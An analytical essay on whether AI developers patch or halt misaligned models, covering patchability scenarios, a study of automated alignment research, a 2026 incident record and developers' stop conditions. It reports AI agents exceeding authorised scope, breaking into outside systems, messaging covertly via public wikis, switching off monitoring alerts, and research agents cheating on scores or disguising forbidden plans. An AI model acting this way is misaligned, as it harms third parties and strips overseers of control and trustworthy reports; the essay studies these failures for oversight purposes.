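A developer that finds misbehaviour can patch it instead of ignoring it or stopping. Martin and Clarke consider patching most dangerous when it works for a while, because each success encourages people to hand over more control.

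By the time the fixes stop working, people depend on the systems, and a failure does far more damage than the early accidents did. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each early fix solves the problem it was meant to solve.

Martin and Clarke think AI development is on course for this middle level of patchability unless techniques improve, because the most workable approach trains systems to produce results that look good to human judges, who may have help from other AIs. Patches can improve the judging for as long as people can tell good results from bad ones. A model with a hidden aim would also lead to this middle level if it could appear aligned without being very capable. But Martin and Clarke leave open the possibility that the methods that produce the most useful systems will also produce systems that developers can fully correct, in which case patching would be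 enough.

Alexander's parable *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, published on Astral Codex Ten, mocks confidence in patching through Decker, a blogger who thinks that testing for particular problems and fixing them will be enough. In the story, demons keep humans as servants. They plan to bring in ten million more, give them super-strength and let them into the plane from which the demons draw their power. Decker asks one demon whether the humans might revolt. The demon isn't worried, because the humans were beaten for every past mistake and did not repeat it. But all of his evidence comes from when the humans were weak. A developer has the same problem when it uses the record of fixes on one generation of models to predict the next.

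When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build a better one. They can do this because the collapse doesn't make flaws in the next bridge harder to find, and because they remain free to build again. AI developers may not be able to count on either condition. Greenblatt explains how training could produce models that hide their flaws without anyone intending it. Companies keep the training methods that produce models that behave well in everyday use. If training also rewards cheating, the methods that survive may be those whose models cheat in training and behave well outside it. A scheming model would fit that description, but so would some less dangerous models.

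Developers also increasingly need AI systems to find faults in other AI systems. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes this as a race in which AI assistance helps overseers keep pace as long as they can catch and correct uncooperative systems. If the overseers fall behind, they lose that help, and loss of control becomes stable.

Martin and Clarke's hope that unfixable early failures would persuade people to slow down depends on people responding well. Their "Compounding Disasters" scenario describes what could happen if people don't. Martin and Clarke assume very strong competitive pressure, very poor decisions and very low patchability. For example, an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies and public trust collapses, or autonomous weapons go rogue and attack cities before people destroy them. Each disaster leaves society less able to cope with the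 next, and AI systems eventually take over during the disorder. These systems can be less capable than those in most of the other scenarios because society is already weakened.

Martin and Clarke are inconsistent about whether the failures could be patched, since they also say that fixes might have been easy but that the damage was too great for anyone to attempt them. Either way, failures that everyone can see do not lead to a stop. Unfixable failures therefore make people safer only if somebody is able and willing to halt deployment. When patches work for a while, the power to halt is harder to use well, because the patches keep removing the misbehaviour that would justify a halt. If a halt ended as soon as the symptom disappeared, the developer could patch the symptom and carry on.

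### How far automated patching has come

Martin and Clarke wrote in 2021, when nobody could measure patchability well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence. In this study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, power seeking and cheating on a task's stated measure of success. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had built a similar agent in March 2026 for faults such as political bias (*A3*).

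For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, and each score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered:

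share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model behaved well in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only one test.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced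 safety researchers closed 20%. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one, which is closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the real difference between its model and the released version may be larger than seven points.

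Given these results, today's common failures can probably be repaired. The improvements carried over to new tests, which suggests that patches can do more than teach a model to pass a particular test. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A hurried developer that trains a model until one embarrassing example goes away is much closer to optimising for a single benchmark than to following the full procedure.

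The study does not establish why the models misbehaved, or whether the training removed the cause. A model fails the deception benchmarks if it states something it knows to be false when pressured. Training might make the model more honest in general, or only under similar pressure. A scheming model would have its own reason to give honest answers on such a test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial developer might well do. They also note that their agents have nothing to work on if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that failures which appear only over days of work would be much slower to study. They first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*; the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

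A monitor found that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The human researchers caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

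The main difficulty for the argument about patchability is that both hopeful and fearful people would have predicted the result. Patches should work on small current models whether they will always work or will fail once systems become much more capable. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same fixes through several generations of models and long periods of further training, and see whether the old failures return in subtler forms. Greenblatt expects uneven progress. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the particular faults he saw will be much reduced within a year, because customers notice them and companies want to sell useful models. But he expects similar faults to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge, which includes much of the research on making AI safe.

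### Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

The whole argument may underestimate people's willingness to stop using AI if its accidents kept getting worse. Martin and Clarke present this objection by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They imagine a history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they gave a temporary advantage, and destroyed the world in the 1950s. That history seems absurd because leaders understood what such a war would do to them. A story in which people keep deploying AI through a series of worsening disasters may be just as absurd.

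Martin even finds some reassurance in the number of times nuclear war nearly happened, drawing on an argument by the researcher Anders Sandberg. If close calls usually ended in annihilation, most histories with many of them would have no survivors. Survivors would therefore mostly see few close calls in their past, especially in the years when arsenals were largest. The Cold War record looks roughly the opposite, which suggests that something was stopping close calls from becoming wars. The same might happen with AI.

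Supporters of response measures can reply with the example of fossil fuels. Martin and Clarke point out that it would be equally unrealistic to imagine a world that refused to industrialise and stopped burning additional fuel as soon as plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Advanced AI could speed up economic growth even more than industrialisation did, so people may treat it as they treated coal and oil, as too valuable to give up because of a harm that is still uncertain.

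Which comparison fits better depends largely on how soon the harm arrives, who suffers it and how clearly people can trace its cause. A leader who starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation against his own country within hours, and nobody will doubt what caused the destruction. A company that burns coal makes money immediately, while the damage builds up over decades and falls mostly on other people, and scientists have to trace the changes in the climate back to emissions.

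AI has some features of each. Many of its small harms are quick, such as Greenblatt's wasted hours or the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But a takeover might come only after years in which the systems made money and people came to depend on them. In that case, people would get early practice at patching small harms without learning how bad a takeover could be.

The harm also falls partly on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A takeover looks more like nuclear war because it would hurt the developer along with everyone else, but the developer would still receive most of the profit from taking the risk and bear only a small part of the possible loss. The cause of the harm is also often much less clear than that of an explosion. Developers can usually establish what an AI system did, but they struggle to tell whether it acted on a bad aim.

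On present evidence, then, the fossil-fuel comparison fits the years before a disaster better than the nuclear one does. The nuclear comparison is also a weaker reason to relax because leaders avoided using nuclear weapons in war after 1945 but kept building them by the thousand. The open scenario requires only that people keep building and deploying AI systems. Leaders also gave up little in an ordinary year by not using the weapons, while AI developers would have to forgo revenue every day.

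These features could change. A frightening accident with an obvious cause would make AI look more like a nuclear weapon, and might change minds quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that until the Hugging Face attack he would have opposed forcing AI companies to slow down. He is one commentator, and was already worried, but his case shows that a warning shot can change views on policy as well as increase fear. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more broadly that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that societies have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

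Even if public opinion can change that fast, work on the power to stop needs to start in advance, because governments can't write a law, train inspectors or negotiate an agreement in the few weeks after an accident. Mowshowitz argues for preparing now so that a slowdown is at least an option, and says the existing tools for one are poor. The need for lead time is a better argument for response measures than the claim that people will never care. It holds even if the nuclear comparison is right, since people who badly want to stop still need a way to do it.

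The case for putting the power to stop first has a problem. If everyone knew about the danger and nobody cared, nobody would create a power to stop, or use it. Response measures can work only if some people care, or if those who will later be tempted to continue agree to limits beforehand. A year before a release, a company might accept a stop condition that it would reject the week before. A regulator or court might enforce one because it does not share in the profits. Support for a measure should therefore depend on whether it moves the decision to a time when people have less reason to continue, or to someone who has less reason to.

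## Do developers stop when they see misbehaviour? The record of 2026

People who argue for detection assume that developers who understand a danger will act on it, but those who argue for response assume that they often won't. There was little evidence either way until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both found their models doing things nobody had authorised, and both stopped some of their work.

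"Stopping" can mean decisions with very different consequences for a developer. A developer that pauses training or testing delays its future models but keeps selling its current ones. If it withholds a finished model, it also gives up expected revenue. If it withdraws a deployed product, it loses existing revenue and disrupts customers who rely on the product. In 2026 developers paused training several times and withheld releases twice, but no developer in the cases below reported withdrawing a product from the public.

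Most of the details in this table come from the developers, who largely chose what to publish and when.

| Case | What people saw | Who saw it | Time until disclosure | What the developer stopped | For how long | Test for restarting | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, by early summer | The model worked around limits on its access and published results where staff had told it not to | OpenAI staff, during limited internal use | At least several weeks; public on 20 July | Staff access to the model | Length not given; access returned several weeks before 20 July | Replays of past failures, in which new monitoring missed only minor ones | OpenAI |
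| Signs before the Hugging Face attack, May to early July | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team in late May; on-call staff on 27 June; security staff on 5 July | About three months for the full timeline; public on 26 August | No reported stop in May or June; cyber evaluations in July | About two days | Repairs to the flaws that staff knew about | On-call staff, then incident responders |
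| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19–20 July | One day after OpenAI made the connection | The evaluation, the main model involved, and some training of models meant for release | Two weeks for that training; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | OpenAI |
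| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, from April | Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | About three months after the first incident; seven days after the review began | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Briefly for internal evaluations; several weeks for most of the training | New monitoring and isolation; manual review of some environments | Anthropic |
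| US government websites, summer | OpenAI agents went beyond what people had asked of them | OpenAI; the evaluator Transluce reported a further suspected case | Weeks or months; public on 25 September | No stop reported at the time | None reported | None reported | OpenAI |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | About five days | Training of its most capable models | About six days, until 1 October | AI agents attacked the new defences and staff fixed the flaws they found | OpenAI |
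| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI, in internal tests | Press report on 28 September | A public release planned for October | No new date reported | None reported | OpenAI |
| Monitoring alerts, disclosed in October | Agents weakened and switched off alerts | OpenAI | Date of the incidents not reported | No stop reported | None reported | None; OpenAI promised reviews and stricter requirements | OpenAI |

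In every case, the company that built the model decided whether to stop and when to start again.

### From the first sign to the first stop

OpenAI had signs of trouble almost two months before it stopped the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

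The agents' activity continued until it crashed a shared internal service on 4 July. Security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The staff took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew about, and let evaluations resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

One OpenAI team had seen the message board six weeks before the July outage, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI later wrote that the early signals should have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI as both missing warnings and failing to act on them.

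This case partly supports both sides of the argument about priorities. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these evaluations, and they might have helped the responders understand what was happening. But the decision on 27 June did not require a subtle diagnosis, because staff already knew that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody intended. No rule required them to stop the run until they knew why.

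OpenAI moved much faster once it knew that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face had announced a breach on 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the breach, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. On 29 July its staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

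OpenAI also withdrew staff access to the long-running model discussed earlier, although its misbehaviour had no victim outside the company. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, but the replay mainly tested the monitoring. It therefore gave staff reason to expect that they would catch misbehaviour, which is a weaker assurance than evidence that the model would behave.

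OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. It had improved the safeguards around one use of its models while evaluations elsewhere in the company ran without them.

Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, before it had confirmed the incidents. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had been able to reach had noticed the access.

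Outsiders found other cases. In September, four researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). OpenAI confirmed the case and said the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). Without such a standard, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents are missing from the table. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

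### What the summer pauses covered

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a wider stop immediately after the attack. That stop covered research runs where models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume once it met new security requirements. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the company linked its agents to the attack. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

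The pause covered only part of AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards was very costly and delayed research, and that it moved staff onto security and alignment. It has not said how much the delay cost. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Accepting this as a running expense is a real sacrifice for a company, but it also gives the company a way to keep training.

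OpenAI also changed how staff should respond to the most severe alerts. On 27 June, they needed a reason to stop the activity. Responders are now expected to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also stopped using higher-risk training environments (sets of tasks, tools and rewards in which a model practises) on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents the decision as a counterpart to OpenAI's pause, though the commentary *Anthropic has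 some alignment problems* calls it smaller. Anthropic's training pause may have lasted longer than OpenAI's two weeks, but it applied only to the riskier environments.

Anthropic had already accepted some delay before any of this became public. It discarded three days of training in February and froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April. It had produced environments faster than it could check them, and had discovered that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Staff rebuilt the system and had to certify each repaired environment before using it again. In a separate security effort that spring, the company redirected about 150 product engineers and paused work on most new features. No outside scandal forced these decisions, so they are better evidence that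 Anthropic is willing to accept delay than anything it did in August.

The repairs were incomplete. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer.

### The September pause and its date

News reports differ on which incident led OpenAI to pause again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents searching federal websites exceeded their instructions in gathering and distributing information. OpenAI disclosed these incidents on Friday 25 September and announced the pause hours later. Transluce separately said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed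 this.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a different trigger for the pause, a research model that gained limited internet access in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, dates that incident to 20 September.

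The accounts are compatible if OpenAI stopped the affected run when it found the problem, then announced a wider pause on the day it disclosed the older government-site incidents. The Associated Press story establishes the order of the announcements, but not that one caused the other. The best-supported date for the September incident is therefore 20 September, and the wider pause lasted about six days.

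OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October without internet access. The public learned of the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

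OpenAI disclosed the monitoring incidents that same month. During two internal coding tasks, its agents had weakened and turned off alerts for a system meant to flag misbehaving models. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), the company did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. A coding agent might switch off an alert because it gets in the way of a task, not to escape notice. But the effect on later detection would be the same, so an unexplained case calls for more caution than its limited damage suggests. OpenAI promised more reviews and stricter requirements, but no pause was reported.

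### Two withheld releases, and products that stayed on sale

OpenAI first slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's capabilities, before any finding that it had misbehaved. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders cannot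 tell how long the slowdown delayed the release.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearer case of a company giving up a planned product because of misalignment. OpenAI shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company acted on test evidence alone, with no reported accident. It kept working on the line of models and later published alignment tests of GPT-6.2.

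No developer reported withdrawing a public product, even though models already offered to customers took part in some of the incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems and, in all four runs, continued after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that these models had run without the commercial versions' safeguards. OpenAI tested this claim and found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

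If that result is right, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have done little to prevent another attack of this kind, so keeping it on sale was defensible and is poor evidence of recklessness. The result would also mean no developer had to choose between selling a profitable product and preventing a danger that its safeguards could not contain.

### AISI's test of Astra

AISI tested a version of Astra in simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cyber activity, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, tampering with software that other systems depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the figures, which AISI published on 28 September.

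They suggest the opposite of what OpenAI's own tests found. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. The company had built simulated tests around the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would target the surrounding security infrastructure when it couldn't solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

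Both results could be accurate. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse even if it attempted attacks no more often. OpenAI counted attempts, in a situation modelled on one famous incident, and it had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions. A model could learn to avoid that kind of violation and still commit others. Either result could also have been distorted if the model detected that it was being tested.

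Neither figure is an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. That version has cyber classifiers switched on, along with monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. AISI's finding is more relevant to evaluators and developers who run the model with safeguards removed, as OpenAI did in July. It is also a reason to doubt that a good score on a test built from the last incident predicts how the model will behave in the next one.

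AISI published its result 25 days after Astra's release began, and OpenAI kept the product available. The publication date does not establish what OpenAI knew when it decided to release Astra.

### Two readings of the same record

On a favourable reading, developers stopped when they understood what was happening, even though this disrupted their plans. Anthropic halted its evaluations within a day of finding suspicious transcripts. OpenAI shut down the research model, put its largest training run on hold for weeks and gave up a planned release. It also called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which made the incident harder to dismiss as an ordinary software fault. Two close competitors slowed their own work in the same summer without a regulator ordering them to, which counts against the view that developers will ignore every warning.

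Critics can answer that the companies stopped only briefly and resumed before they understood the causes. The summer training pause lasted two weeks and the September one about six days. Each company wrote its own restart test and judged whether it had passed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its safety framework as its models approached the limits in it. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI says it will extend them to cover more of training, but the company is not yet bound by limits it can change when it reaches them.

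The charge about causes is partly right. OpenAI did investigate why its agents misbehaved before it restarted the largest run. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for tampering with the systems around them. Tasks that may have had no solution also led agents to try increasingly risky strategies. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the behaviour as outside investigators in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they spent only six days in total on the company's premises.

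To test one possible cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model showed a tendency to break out of its environment and attack other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can contribute to such attacks, though Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

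Anthropic's diagnosis also grew more serious after the first stop. In July the company considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. A month later it also described two alignment problems. The models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. By then the company had resumed its evaluations and most of the paused training, though the investigation was still open. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

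METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to establish whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. By that standard, the pauses were too short wherever work resumed before such an investigation had finished.

The restart tests explain much of the difference. They mostly covered whether staff could contain and monitor a model, which engineers can establish in days or weeks. Finding out whether a model still has the tendency that led to the incident takes longer. OpenAI did require more evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, and Astra's results in the simulated tests were encouraging. But the company has not published a level of misbehaviour that would have kept the run on hold.

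On this evidence, developers will stop work on unreleased models when an incident is serious and clearly their responsibility, but they have been much less willing to keep work paused until they can explain it. That is better than the worst version of the open scenario, but it carries the risk that Martin and Clarke see in patches that work only for a while.

### Cases that would tell the readings apart

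Another two-week pause would settle little, because both sides expect one. A failed restart test would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI's agents had kept finding ways out of the new training environment through October and November. A company committed to its own condition for restarting would have stayed paused, while one that mainly wanted to show it had responded might have narrowed the test or called the remaining flaws minor. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the company had published the test before it knew the result.

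A repeated failure would also help show whether developers stop when they see misbehaviour. If a model cheats or leaves its authorised scope after a developer has announced a repair, the developer could go back to the training that produced the behaviour, or it could add another monitor and continue. The fault behind GPT-6.1 Astra's cancelled release is an early opportunity to check for a recurrence. OpenAI could publish how GPT-6.1 and its successors score on the same test of staying within scope, including versions of the test not used in training.

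Neither company was under much competitive pressure in the summer, since both were dealing with incidents at the same time. Pausing would be harder for a developer that alone had found a serious problem while a rival was weeks from releasing a similar model. If that developer paused anyway and accepted losing its lead, this would support the favourable reading much more than the overlapping pauses in July and August did.

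The most revealing case would involve a commercial model that is already earning money. If evaluators showed that it takes dangerous unauthorised actions with all its normal safeguards running, and that the developer has no reliable fix, the company could no longer object that the tests had removed its protections. Withdrawing the model would be strong evidence that developers act on misbehaviour they know about even when this is expensive, while keeping it on sale and disputing each new finding would be equally strong evidence that they do not.

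Developers may not get many more chances to show how they would respond to misbehaviour. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

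## Stop conditions that bind a developer

When OpenAI's on-call staff let a misbehaving evaluation continue on 27 June 2026, no rule told them how much doubt should be enough to stop it. A stop condition answers that question in advance, before anyone knows which project it will delay. It needs six parts:

1. A trigger: the evidence that sets off the rule, such as an agent entering a system outside its task.
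2. A measurement: how staff look for that evidence, how often, and in which models.
3. A person, or an automatic system, with the job of declaring the trigger met.
4. A required action: what must stop, and how quickly.
5. A restart test: what the developer must show before it resumes.
6. A cost of overriding: what the developer loses if it carries on anyway.

Without a trigger, staff must argue about how serious each finding is while a deadline approaches. If the rule leaves out the measurement, a developer can avoid stopping by not looking for problems. If nobody is responsible for declaring that the trigger has been met, one team may know about a problem that the decision-makers don't, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. If the required action is vague, a developer can claim to have complied by holding a meeting. Without a restart test, work can resume as soon as people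 stop paying attention. And if the developer can override the rule without consequences, the rule only describes what the developer currently intends to do.

The table applies these parts to four documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

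| Part | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model capable of catastrophic harm lacks adequate safeguards | Anthropic has a highly capable model and either a clear lead or only careful rivals | A model can attack well-defended systems without human help | No approved safety case, an unanswered urgent alert, or a flaw that undermines the case |
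| Measurement | Capability tests, repeated as models improve | Anthropic's judgement of its own models and its rivals' | Benchmarks and expert trials | Alignment tests and live monitoring |
| Who declares it met | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Senior leaders, or the monitoring system |
| Required action | No training or deployment | Delay "as needed" | Safeguards during development and before release | The run does not start, or it pauses |
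| Restart test | Safeguards that keep risk acceptable | A strong argument that risk is contained, safeguards as good as careful rivals', or loss of the lead | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | An approved safety case |
| Cost of overriding | Mainly public criticism | Mainly public criticism | Mainly public criticism | Internal audits and leaders' performance reviews |

### What Anthropic's pledge became

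In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, describe this as a commitment to pause. In a footnote, however, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

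Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone.

Under the July revision, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival,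 where the pressure to tolerate misalignment would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it does not commit to pausing.

The new policy gives outsiders more information in exchange. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing largely because rivals would impose that risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. In some cases an external reviewer must also comment publicly, which could embarrass the company, but the reviewer has no power to stop it. The reviewer has 30 days from receiving the report, and Anthropic does not yet require the review to be finished before the board considers the report.

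### If only the careful developer stops

Anthropic says it made the change because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

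The argument requires more than a careless rival. Suppose, for illustration, that the careful developer's models carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carry a 4% risk. If both companies continue, the combined risk is about 6%. If the careful developer stops, its 2% disappears, so stopping makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rival's risk above 6%. For small risks, this gives a simple condition:

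risk from the rival after the other stops > risk from both companies if neither stops

The condition could hold if the rival had been copying the careful developer's safeguards, or if the careful developer's best safety researchers could not continue their work elsewhere. But it becomes harder to meet as the careful developer's own model becomes more dangerous, so a company that has just found serious misalignment in its model has a weaker case for continuing.

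In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic replies that Anthropic's old policy was clearly unconditional, because Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to stop only when others did. The critic calls the change to a conditional promise massive. This overstates how firm the old promise was, since the footnote about competitors had already given Anthropic a way out. But nobody can rely on a promise that its maker will revise when it becomes hard to keep. A rival deciding whether to pause needs to know that Anthropic will still be paused next month.

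Anthropic can fairly answer a charge of bad faith by saying that it changed the policy before facing the situation it feared, which is more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. But by giving this answer, Anthropic would concede that the old pledge did little to bind it, since it could withdraw the pledge without penalty.

Some flexibility is useful because developers write these rules before they understand what they are measuring. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A rule that nobody could correct might stop harmless work or miss dangerous work for years.

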